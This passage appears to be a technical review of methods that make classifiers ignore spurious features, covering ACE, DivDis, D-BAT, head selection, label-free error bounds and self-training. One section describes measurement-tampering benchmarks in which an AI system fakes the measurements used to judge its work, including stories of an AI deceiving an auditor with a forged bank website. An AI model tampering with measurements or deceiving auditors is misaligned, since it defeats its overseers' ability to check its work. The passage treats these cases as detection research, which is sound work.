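| ERM | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

ACE 0.5 leads DivDis by 3.2 points in the worst group, well within the 8.1-point spread of DivDis. Daniels and colleagues call this lead substantial in the text but the two results comparable in the table caption. The caption fits the evidence better. If each figure comes from three runs, as in the main experiment, the standard error of the difference is about five points, larger than the lead.

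The 17.8-point lead on backgrounds is much clearer. The source data had no background labels, yet the second head of ACE 0.5 learned to recognise backgrounds with 90.7% accuracy. DivDis recognised birds nearly as well as ACE 0.5, but its other head was far less accurate on backgrounds. The combined score would be misleading here, because ACE 0.5 leads by almost ten points averaged over both features but by less than two on birds.

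Setting the bound to 0.1 removed nearly all the benefit. ACE 0.1 beats ERM by 2.8 points in worst-group accuracy, but both methods have spreads of more than ten points. Standard Waterbirds has a mix rate of 0.5, so a bound of 0.1 is true but very loose, and it allows the muddled pair described above. The paper's claim that ACE remains robust to incomplete correlations therefore applies to ACE 0.5, but not clearly to ACE 0.1.

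The proof does not cover a problem that arises when the correlation is incomplete. A head that follows the background perfectly misclassifies all 240 source images whose background and label conflict, so the pair of heads that minimises the target loss no longer minimises the source loss. In a second experiment, Daniels and colleagues removed this problem by training one head on background labels. Worst-group accuracy on birds rose to 75.6% for ACE 0.5, with a spread of 7.0 points, and to 50.3% for D-BAT. It hardly changed for DivDis (66.9%) and ACE 0.1 (54.3%).

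All of these figures are well below the roughly 86% that Lee and colleagues reported for both DivDis and the reweighting method JTT after tuning with group labels. Some of the gap must come from that tuning. The comparison with ACE did not include JTT or any other reweighting method, so these results give no reason to prefer ACE to reweighting when the source data include minority examples.

### Telling real successes from faked ones

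The last experiment applies ACE to measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates the measurements people use to judge its work. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing whether a classifier can detect tampering, and Daniels and colleagues used two of them.

Each example in "Diamond in a Vault" is a short Python program. A list called a vault starts with a diamond in it, and code written for a protector and a robber then changes the vault. Three measurements record the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber's code removes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains, and the protector's code has already overwritten the functions that report shine and contents. All three measurements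 are therefore positive even though the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, where the measurements are positive and the diamond is still there.

The 5,000 trusted training programs are built from 29 templates that cannot cause tampering, and half of the programs keep the diamond. The 20,000 untrusted programs also draw on 76 harder templates. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have only negative measurements, and 15% have conflicting measurements.

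For the "Generated Stories" dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI with a profit target and a plan for reaching it. In some of them, the AI plans to deceive the auditor, for example with a forged bank website. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what the auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank, and reading the transaction records. The ground-truth label is GPT-4's answer to whether the money would really be in the account, so a classifier trained on this dataset learns to match GPT-4's judgement rather than an observed fact. The training set has 3,825 stories, 11% of them trusted.

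Here the core feature is the real outcome and the spurious feature is a full set of positive measurements. On untrusted examples they conflict in only one direction, because a good outcome almost always produces good measurements. Daniels and colleagues therefore used only the pattern $(0,1)$, a bad outcome with good measurements. ACE picks the examples most likely to have this pattern and trains head 1 to answer "bad" and head 2 to answer "good" on them. Head 1 is therefore the outcome classifier and the one to keep.

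They trained CodeGen-350M on the diamond programs and Pythia-1B on the stories, and used ACE 0.1. The score is the AUROC for real against fake positives, which measures only the ranking. Four other methods provided the comparison:

- One baseline learns to separate good from bad outcomes on trusted examples alone.
- Another uses the model's prediction that all measurements will be positive.
- DivDis uses the untrusted examples as its target data.
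- Probing for evidence of tampering trains a classifier to separate untrusted examples with contradictory measurements from all trusted ones. It then treats a resemblance to the contradictory cases as a sign of tampering.

Over eight random seeds, the probe did best on both datasets, with an AUROC of 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamond programs. On the stories, ACE was behind the probe but well ahead of the two baselines. DivDis scored lower than ACE on both datasets, with a larger gap on the stories.

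The probe has an advantage in these datasets because failed tampering leaves contradictory measurements in 15% of the untrusted diamond programs. Daniels and colleagues reasonably suggest that ACE could be useful against a system skilled enough never to leave such traces, but they did not test this. One test would be to remove the contradictory cases from training, which would leave the probe without its positive examples and should make little difference to ACE.

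The abstract also says that ACE does not use the untrusted measurements. Its labels do not rely on them, but ACE may still have used them indirectly. Detectors in this benchmark start from a model already trained to predict all the measurements, including the tampered ones, and the task description implies that ACE started from the same model.

The bound was also favourable. Fake positives make up 10% of the untrusted diamond programs, which is exactly the bound of ACE 0.1, and roughly 15% of the untrusted stories. Someone monitoring a real system would not know how often it tampers. The test examples are also cleaner than the training examples, because Roger and colleagues excluded from the diamond validation set every case in which the diamond was safe but some measurement would have been positive without it.

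The scores depend heavily on the starting model. Roger and colleagues measured 0.95 and 0.86 for the same probe, up to a tenth lower than in the later experiment. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in how the measurement predictor was trained caused the gap, and they warn against comparing results between the two papers.

Because untrusted examples are also harder than trusted ones, ACE could fill its quota with difficult but genuine cases. To address this, Daniels and colleagues propose adding domain adaptation, which trains a network to represent source and target data similarly. Such methods cannot replace the disagreement term, because Pagliardini and colleagues found that several of them did no better than ERM when the spurious feature matched the label completely.

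### Commercial interest and replication

Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the ACE paper, founded Aligned AI, an Oxford company that partly funded the work. The US National Institute on Aging also supported the work. According to the paper, a patent is pending. Prosecution Insights' *Systems and Methods for Improved Training of Machine Learning Models* reproduces the US patent office's response to an application that Aligned AI filed in April 2023. The application doesn't use the name ACE, but it claims a loss that favours disagreement between heads on a subset of the unlabelled data, and one claim covers choosing the subset with the most disagreement. In January 2026 the examiner rejected all 20 claims as obvious given earlier patent applications. The rejection was not final, so the company could still amend the claims or contest the rejection.

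The company had promoted an algorithm called ACE two years before the paper appeared. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reported ACE's results on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Agents trained this way often run past a coin placed elsewhere. According to Kahn, the best earlier agent got the coin 59% of the time, about four points more than random play. The ACE agent got it 72% of the time after 50 examples with the coin in new places. The 2025 paper has no experiments with game-playing agents, so it does not test this result.

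As of October 2026, no one outside the original team appears to have published a test of ACE like the one Benoit and colleagues ran on DivDis and D-BAT.

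## Choosing a hypothesis and estimating its error with few or no target labels

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE each produce several classifiers that fit the source labels, and nothing in their training objectives favours the one that recognises birds. Choosing it therefore requires information that training did not use. In their main comparison, Daniels and colleagues matched heads to features using test labels, so their scores for all three methods are what a perfect choice would give.

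### Three ways to choose a head

Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose a head. One, active querying, ranks the target images by how much the heads' predictions differ, $\sum_{i\neq j}|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|$. A person labels the few images at the top of the list, and the head with the highest accuracy on them is selected. Another, random querying, uses a random sample of target images instead. It needs more labels, but the person can supply them before training because the choice of images doesn't depend on the heads.

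The third way to choose a hypothesis needs no target labels. Grad-CAM, a visualisation technique, highlights the regions of an image that most affect a prediction. On a source image from MNIST-CIFAR, two DivDis heads predicted the same label, but Grad-CAM highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other. Anyone who knows that the task is about vehicles can choose the right head from that image. If a dataset includes object outlines, a program could compare them with the highlighted regions instead. The method works only if the two features occupy different parts of the image, as a bird and its background do. It would help little with staining differences between hospitals, which affect the whole slide.

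### Why one disputed label can be enough

Take two heads and two possible labels. If the heads disagree on an image, exactly one of them is right, and the true label shows which. If they agree, they are both right or both wrong, and the label changes both scores by the same amount. Let $d$ be the share of target images on which the heads disagree, and $q$ the share of those on which head 1 is right. Then

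$$\text{accuracy}_1-\text{accuracy}_2=dq-d(1-q)=d(2q-1),$$

and the images on which the heads agree drop out.

For a perfect bird head and a perfect background head, $q=1$, and any one disputed label is enough to identify the better head. Real heads are imperfect. If $q=0.8$, one randomly drawn disputed label identifies the better head 80% of the time, and a majority vote of 16 such labels identifies it about 99% of the time.

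Randomly chosen labels help choose between heads only if at least one falls on a target image where the heads disagree. If the heads disagree on a fraction $d$ of target images, the chance that $m$ random labels include such an image is $1-(1-d)^m$. For this chance to be at least 95%, a user needs 5 labels when the heads disagree on half of the images, 29 when they disagree on a tenth, and 299 when they disagree on a hundredth. On MNIST-CIFAR, Lee and colleagues found that one actively chosen label was enough to choose the better head, while random querying worked with 32.

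They also prove a general bound. If the best of $N$ heads has an error rate lower than the second best by $\Delta$, then

$$m=\frac{2(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels select it with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof asks for enough labels to measure every head's error to within $\Delta/2$. With two heads, $\Delta=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound gives 36 labels, and with 20 heads only 54, so extra heads cost little. At $\Delta=0.1$, though, two heads already need 877. A perfect bird head and a perfect background head with a mix rate of 0.1 have this gap, and 29 labels are enough for them. The bound is so loose because it treats each head's errors separately and ignores that most images count equally for both.

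Active querying selects the most disputed images, which are not a representative sample, and the bound does not account for this. Some of these images may be outliers that belong to no class, and most may come from one minority group. In the CelebA target data that Daniels and colleagues use, dark-haired women outnumber blond men 49 to 1 among the conflicting images, so 16 conflicting images drawn at random would include no blond man 72% of the time. A head that classifies every blond man as dark-haired could then get a perfect score. Sixteen labels can therefore identify the head with the better average accuracy but provide little information about accuracy on the worst group.

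### How far a few labels go

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two baselines given the same number of target labels, from 4 to 128, on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. The first adds the labelled examples, all from minority groups, to the source data and trains by ERM. The second, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains a network by ERM on the source data and then refits only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. DFR made much better use of its labels than ERM did. DivDis with 4 labels still had higher worst-group accuracy than either baseline with 128, and it remained clearly ahead when it randomly chose which examples to label.

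DivDis uses the labels to choose between two finished classifiers, which takes one bit of information. DFR needs them to fit a layer of weights on top of features from a network trained only on images where bird and background agree. DivDis also used the unlabelled target images, which the baselines did not have. The curves are good evidence that unlabelled images can replace many labels when the correlation is complete. Running DFR on the features of a DivDis network would separate the value of those features from the value of choosing a head, but the curves don't include that comparison.

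### Weighting the heads instead of choosing one

A user who picks one head throws away whatever the others have learned, and one wrong label can lead to the wrong pick. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, first released with "Test-Time" in the title, keep every head and weight it by its record on a few target labels. In their method, HyRe, head $k$ gets the weight

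$$w_k=\frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}},$$

where $L_k$ is, for classification, the number of labelled examples the head gets wrong. An example on which all heads agree multiplies every numerator by the same factor and leaves the weights alone, so here too only disputed labels matter.

With two heads, one disputed label moves the weights from 50–50 to 73–27. HyRe is slower when good heads are rare. If one head out of 100 follows the bird and 99 follow the background, the bird head has a weight of under 3% after one disputed label and 60% after five, whereas picking the best head would find it after one. But with HyRe, a single mislabelled example cannot eliminate a good head. HyRe counts errors for the same reason, instead of using cross-entropy, which has no upper limit on a single example. On a set of prompts that a chatbot should refuse, ten labels gave 71.3% accuracy with error counts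 and 62.3% with cross-entropy.

HyRe makes its heads differ by adding the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to each head, without a loss term that favours disagreement. Its main application is to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would prefer them. The task is ambiguous because people want different things, and the few labels come from the user or domain in question. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of preference tests, for two reward models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. HyRe used separate labels for each test distribution.

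| Weights | 2B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model, no added heads | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| Equal weights | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe, 1 label | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe, 5 labels | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| HyRe, 10 labels | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best weights, found with the test set | 93.1% | 97.2% |

The paper claims an improvement with one to five labels, but for the smaller model, using one label worsened the result and using five improved it by a tenth of a point. The last row shows that some combinations of the heads were much better than any that could be found with ten labels.

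Weighting also cannot go beyond what the heads have learned. On a dataset of harmlessness judgements, HyRe raised accuracy from the original model's 52.2% to 57.7%. Fine-tuning on that dataset reached 73.3% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness to 32.1%. On four datasets from the WILDS benchmark, HyRe did no better than equal weights. Lee and colleagues suggest that these shifts are structural and that no head had learned the right behaviour. One of the four is CivilComments, where the shift concerns demographic groups, so HyRe's results on preference data are weak evidence of how it would handle subgroup shift. HyRe might do better with heads trained by DivDis or ACE, but its experiments do not include them.

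### Tuning with and without group labels

Before choosing a head, researchers must choose training settings, which also requires information. They often try many settings and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires a group label for every validation example. The table from Lee and colleagues reports worst-group test accuracy when settings are chosen by average accuracy instead. CVaR DRO and LfF, like JTT, put more weight on examples that are hard for a model.

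| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Points lost | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 4.6 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 24.2 | 81.1% | 40.6% | 40.5 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 13.9 | 64.4% | 36.1% | 28.3 |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 33.9 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 52.8 |

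Much of the reweighting methods' success comes from the group labels used in tuning. Average accuracy is a poor criterion for tuning because the minority groups hardly affect it. For example, blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training data. If they are JTT's worst group and equally rare in the validation data, its 40.5-point loss on them lowers average accuracy by only a third of a point, which a small gain on dark-haired women can outweigh.

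DivDis lost 4.6 points on Waterbirds and none on CelebA, though its CelebA result was only five points above guessing. Without group labels, DivDis was the best of the four methods on both datasets.

Lee and colleagues argue that labelled source data alone are enough to tune DivDis. Over a grid of weights for its two target terms, average source accuracy, average target accuracy and worst-group target accuracy rose and fell together. Daniels and colleagues object that this should fail when the correlation is complete, since a classifier that uses only the background then has perfect source accuracy. Both claims can be true, because the grids came from the ordinary benchmarks, whose source data include minority examples. On datasets with complete correlations, Daniels and colleagues found that DivDis's source validation loss was roughly uncorrelated with its test error. For ACE, lower source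 loss went with higher test error. Source loss was a good guide only for D-BAT, probably because it rises when the disagreement term starts to override the source labels.

For ACE, Daniels and colleagues instead use the total validation loss, which is the sum of the source loss on held-out labelled images and the target loss on held-out unlabelled ones. To make runs comparable, they set the weight on the target loss to one and use the same bound on the mix rate for every run, whatever values were used in training. This total correlated almost perfectly with ACE's test accuracy. For DivDis and D-BAT, the correlation was strong only near the mix rate that each loss assumes. On ordinary Waterbirds, choosing a D-BAT model by total validation loss gave extremely poor results, and they switched to source accuracy.

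An ACE user can therefore tune without target labels, which neither older method allows under a complete correlation. But the validation loss, like the training loss, can be just as low when two heads disagree because of the weather as when they disagree because one bases its predictions on the bird.

### Inferring the mix rate

ACE still needs a lower bound on the mix rate, which Daniels and colleagues propose to find by training with a range of bounds and comparing the validation loss. ACE averages this loss over the selected images, so it should stay about level until the bound passes the true rate. Beyond it, some selected images have no real conflict, and the loss jumps. The user picks the highest bound before the jump. In the earlier batch of ten images, once the heads are trained, the average loss per selected image rises from 0.02 to 1.55 when ACE selects a third image for each pattern.

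In practice the jump is less sharp. Daniels and colleagues trained ACE over a grid of values for the total bound and the bound for the rarer pattern, then smoothed the resulting losses. The signal was very strong for digits stacked with vehicles or clothing, but only moderate for Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. A user therefore needs a rule for how large a rise counts as a jump. Daniels and colleagues take the highest bound whose loss lies within the 20th percentile, but in discussing limitations they describe the threshold as 20% of the range of losses, which is a different rule.

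They call the threshold ad hoc because they chose it knowing the true mix rates and the test results. It will look reasonable on the four datasets they fitted it to, and they did not try it on a fifth. The search also takes many training runs. Someone who can name the suspected spurious feature can instead inspect 100 random target images and count the conflicts, which requires no training. At a true mix rate of 0.1, this estimate is within about six percentage points of the true rate 95% of the time.

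### Bounding the error without labels

The labels used to choose a head don't measure its overall accuracy, because they cover only images on which the heads disagree. On those images, a head that predicts the bird perfectly scores 100% and one that predicts the background perfectly scores zero, regardless of their accuracy on the other images. Labels for 16 randomly chosen images give an unbiased estimate, but its standard error is 7.5 percentage points for a head that is 90% accurate. Several methods therefore try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled target data.

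Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derive an upper limit on the error. The disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers is their rate of disagreement on the target data minus their rate of disagreement on the source data:

$$\Delta(h,h')=\epsilon_T(h,h')-\epsilon_S(h,h').$$

If $h'$ is the true labelling $y^*$, disagreement is simply error, so $\epsilon_T(h)=\epsilon_S(h)+\Delta(h,y^*)$. Nobody knows $y^*$ on the target data. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with a critic, a classifier trained to agree with $h$ on source data and to disagree with it on target data as much as possible. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

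$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\hat\epsilon_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}},$$

where the hats mark values measured on $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target examples. The last term covers sampling error. With 5,000 examples of each kind and $\delta=0.01$ it is 4.8 percentage points.

The critic has nearly the same objective as D-BAT's second model, but it serves as a worst case, so its predictions don't need to be correct. Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the critic to linear functions of either the network's outputs or the features it learned from source data. Without some restriction, a critic could disagree with $h$ on every target image, which would make the bound useless.

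Restricting the critic to linear functions of the features can also make the bound too low when the critic shares a shortcut with $h$. Suppose $h$ classifies Waterbirds-CC images by background, with a source error of zero and a target error of 50%. If the features also describe the bird, a linear critic can use it to disagree with $h$ on half of the target images, which gives a valid bound of 50% plus the sampling term. If the features describe only the background, no linear critic can separate the birds, and the bound may be far too low. A poor training loss for the critic can also make the bound too low, so Rosenfeld and Garg designed a new loss, which produced more disagreement than earlier losses in their experiments.

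Rosenfeld and Garg report that the bound held effectively 100% of the time, even where accuracy fell by 70 points. Their benchmarks cover corrupted images, style changes, satellite photographs and new subtypes of known classes, but not Waterbirds or CelebA. They point out that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound, so a user cannot confirm the assumption without target labels.

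Every method needs an assumption of this kind. The two people in the earlier example have identical data, but one wants to classify animals and the other backgrounds. If both use the background classifier, its target error is zero for the person who wants to classify backgrounds and equal to the mix rate for the other. A method that estimates the error from these data must give both people the same number, so it is wrong for at least one of them. An upper bound is valid for both only if it is at least as high as the mix rate.

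### Where performance predictors fail

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods that predict performance without target labels, on 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it computed the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. A correlation of 1 means the method ranks the models correctly, and −1 means it ranks them in reverse. The three datasets with the lowest average correlations were Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays in which race and sex are the spurious features. The table compares them with CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs.

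| Method | Basis of the prediction | CIFAR-10-C | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | Share of images above a confidence threshold | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| DoC | Change in average confidence | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.37 | −0.75 |
| Dispersion | Separation of the predicted classes | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Agreement | Agreement between models | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.16 | −0.53 |
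| COT | Predicted against expected label frequencies | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.79 |
| Average of all ten | | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.25 |

Yu and colleagues call a method effective if it scores above 0.7, and no method did so on more than one of the three subgroup datasets. DoC worked on Waterbirds but ranked the CheXpert models almost in reverse order, so a user could not have known in advance which method to trust.

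Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence makes error estimates too low. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women classifies blond men as dark-haired with high confidence, so a method such as ATC, which counts confident predictions as correct, misses these errors.

COT's reversed rankings probably have another cause. For each of these three datasets, the test set contains only the worst group, so all its images have the same label. COT assumes that labels are as frequent in the test set as in the validation data. In Waterbirds, only about a fifth of the validation images show waterbirds, so a model that correctly classifies every test image as a waterbird has predictions furthest from the assumed frequencies and gets the worst score. A test set with only one label would cause this failure even without a spurious feature.

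A control experiment by Yu and colleagues helps to separate the two causes. They applied five methods, including ATC and Agreement but not COT, to one class at a time in PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These test sets also have a single label, but no strong spurious correlation. The average rank correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 for every class. A one-label test set is therefore not enough to explain the failure of those five methods. Spurious correlation is the more likely cause, although PACS differs from the subgroup datasets in other ways too.

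### Why agreement misleads when models share a shortcut

Agreement between separately trained models is a natural sign of accuracy if their mistakes are independent and there are many ways to be wrong. With two labels and a shared shortcut, neither condition holds. Consider waterbirds on land, and two models that each classify a share $a$ of them correctly, with independent errors within the group. They agree on a share

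$$a^2+(1-a)^2,$$

which is the same for $a$ and for $1-a$. Two models that follow the background and get 2% of these birds right agree on 96% of them, exactly as often as two models that get 98% right. Below 50% accuracy, the relationship runs backwards. Models with 20% accuracy agree on 68% of the images, and better models with 40% accuracy agree on only 52%. The Agreement method in *ODP-Bench* is more elaborate, since it fits a trend across many models, but it depends on the same signal.

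Disagreement is more informative than agreement. Whenever two classifiers give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least their rate of disagreement. If two heads disagree on half of the target images, at least one of them has an error rate of 25% or more. This bound holds for any shift and needs no labels. Agreement gives no similar guarantee, because the heads may all have learned the background.

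## When a model's own pseudo-labels remove a spurious feature and when they reinforce it

ACE deliberately gives its two heads conflicting pseudo-labels. In ordinary self-training, a single model labels the unlabelled target images, trains on those labels, and then labels the images again. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that under certain conditions this process removes a spurious feature from the model, even though it adds no information about the true labels. The paper also shows that when self-training starts from a worse model, it makes the model rely on that feature more.

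### Training on one's own labels

Their theory concerns a linear classifier that predicts the positive label if the score $w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2$ is above zero, where $x_1$ is the core feature and $x_2$ the spurious one. In the source data, $x_2$ is correlated with the label $y$. In the target data, the two labels are equally common, and $x_2$ is normally distributed with mean zero and independent of both $x_1$ and $y$.

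The pseudo-label of an image is the sign of its score $t$. With $e^{-yt}$, a common loss for labelled data, the loss on the pseudo-label is $e^{-|t|}$, so training pushes every score away from zero. Entropy minimisation does almost the same thing without explicit labels, by lowering the entropy of the model's predictions to make them more certain. This entropy matches $e^{-|t|}$ up to a constant factor. Chen and colleagues prove that if the model relabels the images after every gradient step, pseudo-labelling takes exactly the same steps as minimising $e^{-|t|}$.

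The quantity to minimise is

$$L(w)=\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-|w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2|}\right].$$

Doubling all the weights would lower this loss without changing a single prediction, so the algorithm rescales $w$ to length one after each step.

### How the spurious weight shrinks

The shape of $e^{-|t|}$, which has a sharp peak at zero and is convex on either side, makes $w_2$ shrink even though the loss does not explicitly penalise it.

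Suppose the core feature contributes 2 to an image's score, and the spurious feature adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The loss is $e^{-2}=0.14$ without the spurious feature and 0.21 with it (the average of $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-3}$), so reducing the spurious feature's weight $w_2$ lowers the loss. If the core feature contributes nothing, the loss is 1 without the spurious feature and $e^{-1}=0.37$ with it, so increasing $w_2$ lowers the loss.

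Chen and colleagues show that, for any given spread of the spurious part, images whose core part lies beyond some threshold push the spurious weight down, while images with a core part close to zero push it up. This holds even when the core part points to the wrong label, because the loss is the same for a score and its negative. If the first effect outweighs the second across the target data, each gradient step reduces $w_2$ and increases $w_1$, and rescaling to length one preserves the change.

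### What the theorem requires

$w_2$ can grow even when the average loss on the target data is low. Suppose the classifier is already certain about most images and the core feature contributes almost nothing to its predictions on the rest. The images it is certain about have almost no effect on the gradient, so the others determine the direction of training and increase $w_2$. This resembles a subgroup problem in which a model is confident about the majority groups and relies on the background for the others.

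The main theorem rules this out with two assumptions:

- The core feature comes from a mixture of single-peaked distributions that are neither too wide nor too narrow, and some classifier that uses only the core feature separates them well.
- The starting classifier has a low target loss and a core weight of at least one half, and the spurious part of its score varies little.

Under these assumptions, the spurious weight falls below any chosen $\varepsilon$ after a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With a finite target set, the number of unlabelled examples needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the remaining spurious weight takes 16 times as many examples.

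The second assumption is strict. Chen and colleagues give 0.03 as a workable constant in the limit on the variance of the spurious part, which corresponds to a standard deviation of at most 0.17. They also prove a stronger result, that self-training reaches the best possible classifier when the core feature has one normal distribution per class. Their formula for this case allows a starting error of at most about 0.8%, even with the most favourable variances. The proofs therefore do not cover the starting accuracies of around 80% typical of their experiments. However, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and self-training can work from much less accurate starting classifiers.

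### One good start and one bad start

Take a core feature with mean 3 for positive images and −3 for negative ones, and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The spurious feature has mean zero and a standard deviation of 4. For a positive image, the score has mean $\mu=3w_1$ and variance $s^2=w_1^2+16w_2^2$. The target accuracy is $\Phi(\mu/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the loss is

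$$L=e^{s^2/2}\left[e^{-\mu}\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{s}-s\right)+e^{\mu}\,\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{\mu}{s}-s\right)\right].$$

| Core weight | Spurious weight | Loss | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.081 | 99.9% |
| 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.130 | 97% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.195 | 83% |
| 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.199 | 75% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.198 | 71% |
| 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.191 | 59% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.189 | 50% |

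Small gradient steps always reduce the loss, which peaks near the fourth row, so training moves a classifier away from that row. A classifier that starts at (0.80, 0.60) moves up the table, loses its weight on the spurious feature and ends at 99.9% accuracy. One that starts at (0.60, 0.80) moves down the table and ends at chance accuracy. The loss falls steadily in both runs, so a user without target labels could easily mistake the second for a success.

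The 75% turning point is specific to this example. If the spurious feature also had a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the score would be the same for all weight vectors of length one, and starting from any positive core weight would lead to the correct classifier.

### Coloured digits and celebrity faces

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on networks with several layers. Their ten-class coloured MNIST is like the one used to test D-BAT, but colour follows the class in the source data only with a given probability. A two-class version separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In their version of CelebA, the label is gender and the spurious feature is hair colour, the reverse of the usual task. The source data contain only 1,250 blond men and 1,749 women with other hair colours, and the 57,000 unlabelled target images keep the natural proportions.

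| Task | Target accuracy before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81% | 88% |
| Two-class coloured MNIST | 94% | 96% |
| Ten-class coloured MNIST, correlation 0.95 | 82% | 91% |
| Ten-class coloured MNIST, correlation 0.97 | 72% | 67% |

Raising the correlation from 0.95 to 0.97 turned a gain of nine points into a loss of five. The classifier trained at 0.97 still had 98% accuracy on source test images, so checking source accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The harmful run lasted 50 passes through the data, compared with 300 for the successful one, so the table does not show how far accuracy would have fallen with longer training.

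On two-class MNIST, Chen and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from the predicted mechanism. For each grey digit, they varied the colour and recorded the mean and spread of the network's scores. The theory predicts that self-training keeps the sign of the mean, moves it further from zero and reduces the spread. This happened for 9,251 of 10,000 test images. Self-training corrected the predictions for 349 images and introduced 86 new errors. Some of the new errors were on images that the source classifier had got right only because their colour happened to help, and colour had less influence after self-training.

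### Why a complete correlation remains unsolved

Self-training helped on CelebA even though the correlation in the source data is complete, because the starting model was good enough. Blond hair is much more common among women than among men in CelebA as a whole, so a classifier that used only hair colour would do badly on the target images. The starting model was 81% accurate, so it must already have relied largely on other features. The source labels don't guarantee such a start. On Waterbirds-CC, ERM classified only 7% of the worst group correctly, so most of its pseudo-labels for that group would be wrong.

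A smaller example shows why self-training cannot repair this. Let the bird be $x_1=\pm1$ and the background $x_2=\pm1$, with both values of each equally common and a mix rate of $r$. The loss is then

$$(1-r)\,e^{-|w_1+w_2|}+r\,e^{-|w_1-w_2|}.$$

Swapping $w_1$ and $w_2$ leaves the self-training loss unchanged. At $r=0.5$, the pure bird classifier and the pure background classifier both have a loss of 0.37, and training ends with the classifier that uses whichever feature started with the larger weight. Adding the source loss doesn't help, because with a complete correlation it is also the same for both features. If simplicity bias has already led the network to rely on the background, self-training removes the bird feature.

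In the theory of Chen and colleagues, the spurious feature has a single bell-shaped distribution and only the core feature forms separate clusters, which favours the core feature. This example differs because the background is either water or land, which seems closer to two clusters.

If the mix rate $r$ is below 0.5, moving some weight from the bird to the background lowers the loss even for a perfect bird classifier, because the two features usually agree and together give more confident scores. At $r=0.1$, the best weights among classifiers that favor the bird are about 0.88 on the bird and 0.47 on the background. Self-training therefore removes the spurious feature completely only when the two features are independent in the target data. DivDis's mutual-information loss is proper under the same condition.

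### A stronger student with a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong training, the pseudo-labels come from a separate teacher that is smaller or less capable than the pretrained student that trains on them. The student often becomes more accurate than its teacher. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, examine what happens when minority groups are rare in either model's data. They write $\eta_\ell$ for the minority share in the teacher's labelled data and $\eta_u$ for the minority share in the unlabelled data that the student trains on. With two features, $\eta_u$ is the mix rate of the unlabelled data.

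Their theory covers linear regression on pretrained features. If teacher and student represent the groups in unrelated ways and unlabelled data are plentiful, the errors above the unavoidable noise are proportional to

$$\text{teacher: } p_T+(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2M,\qquad \text{student: } 1+(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2M.$$

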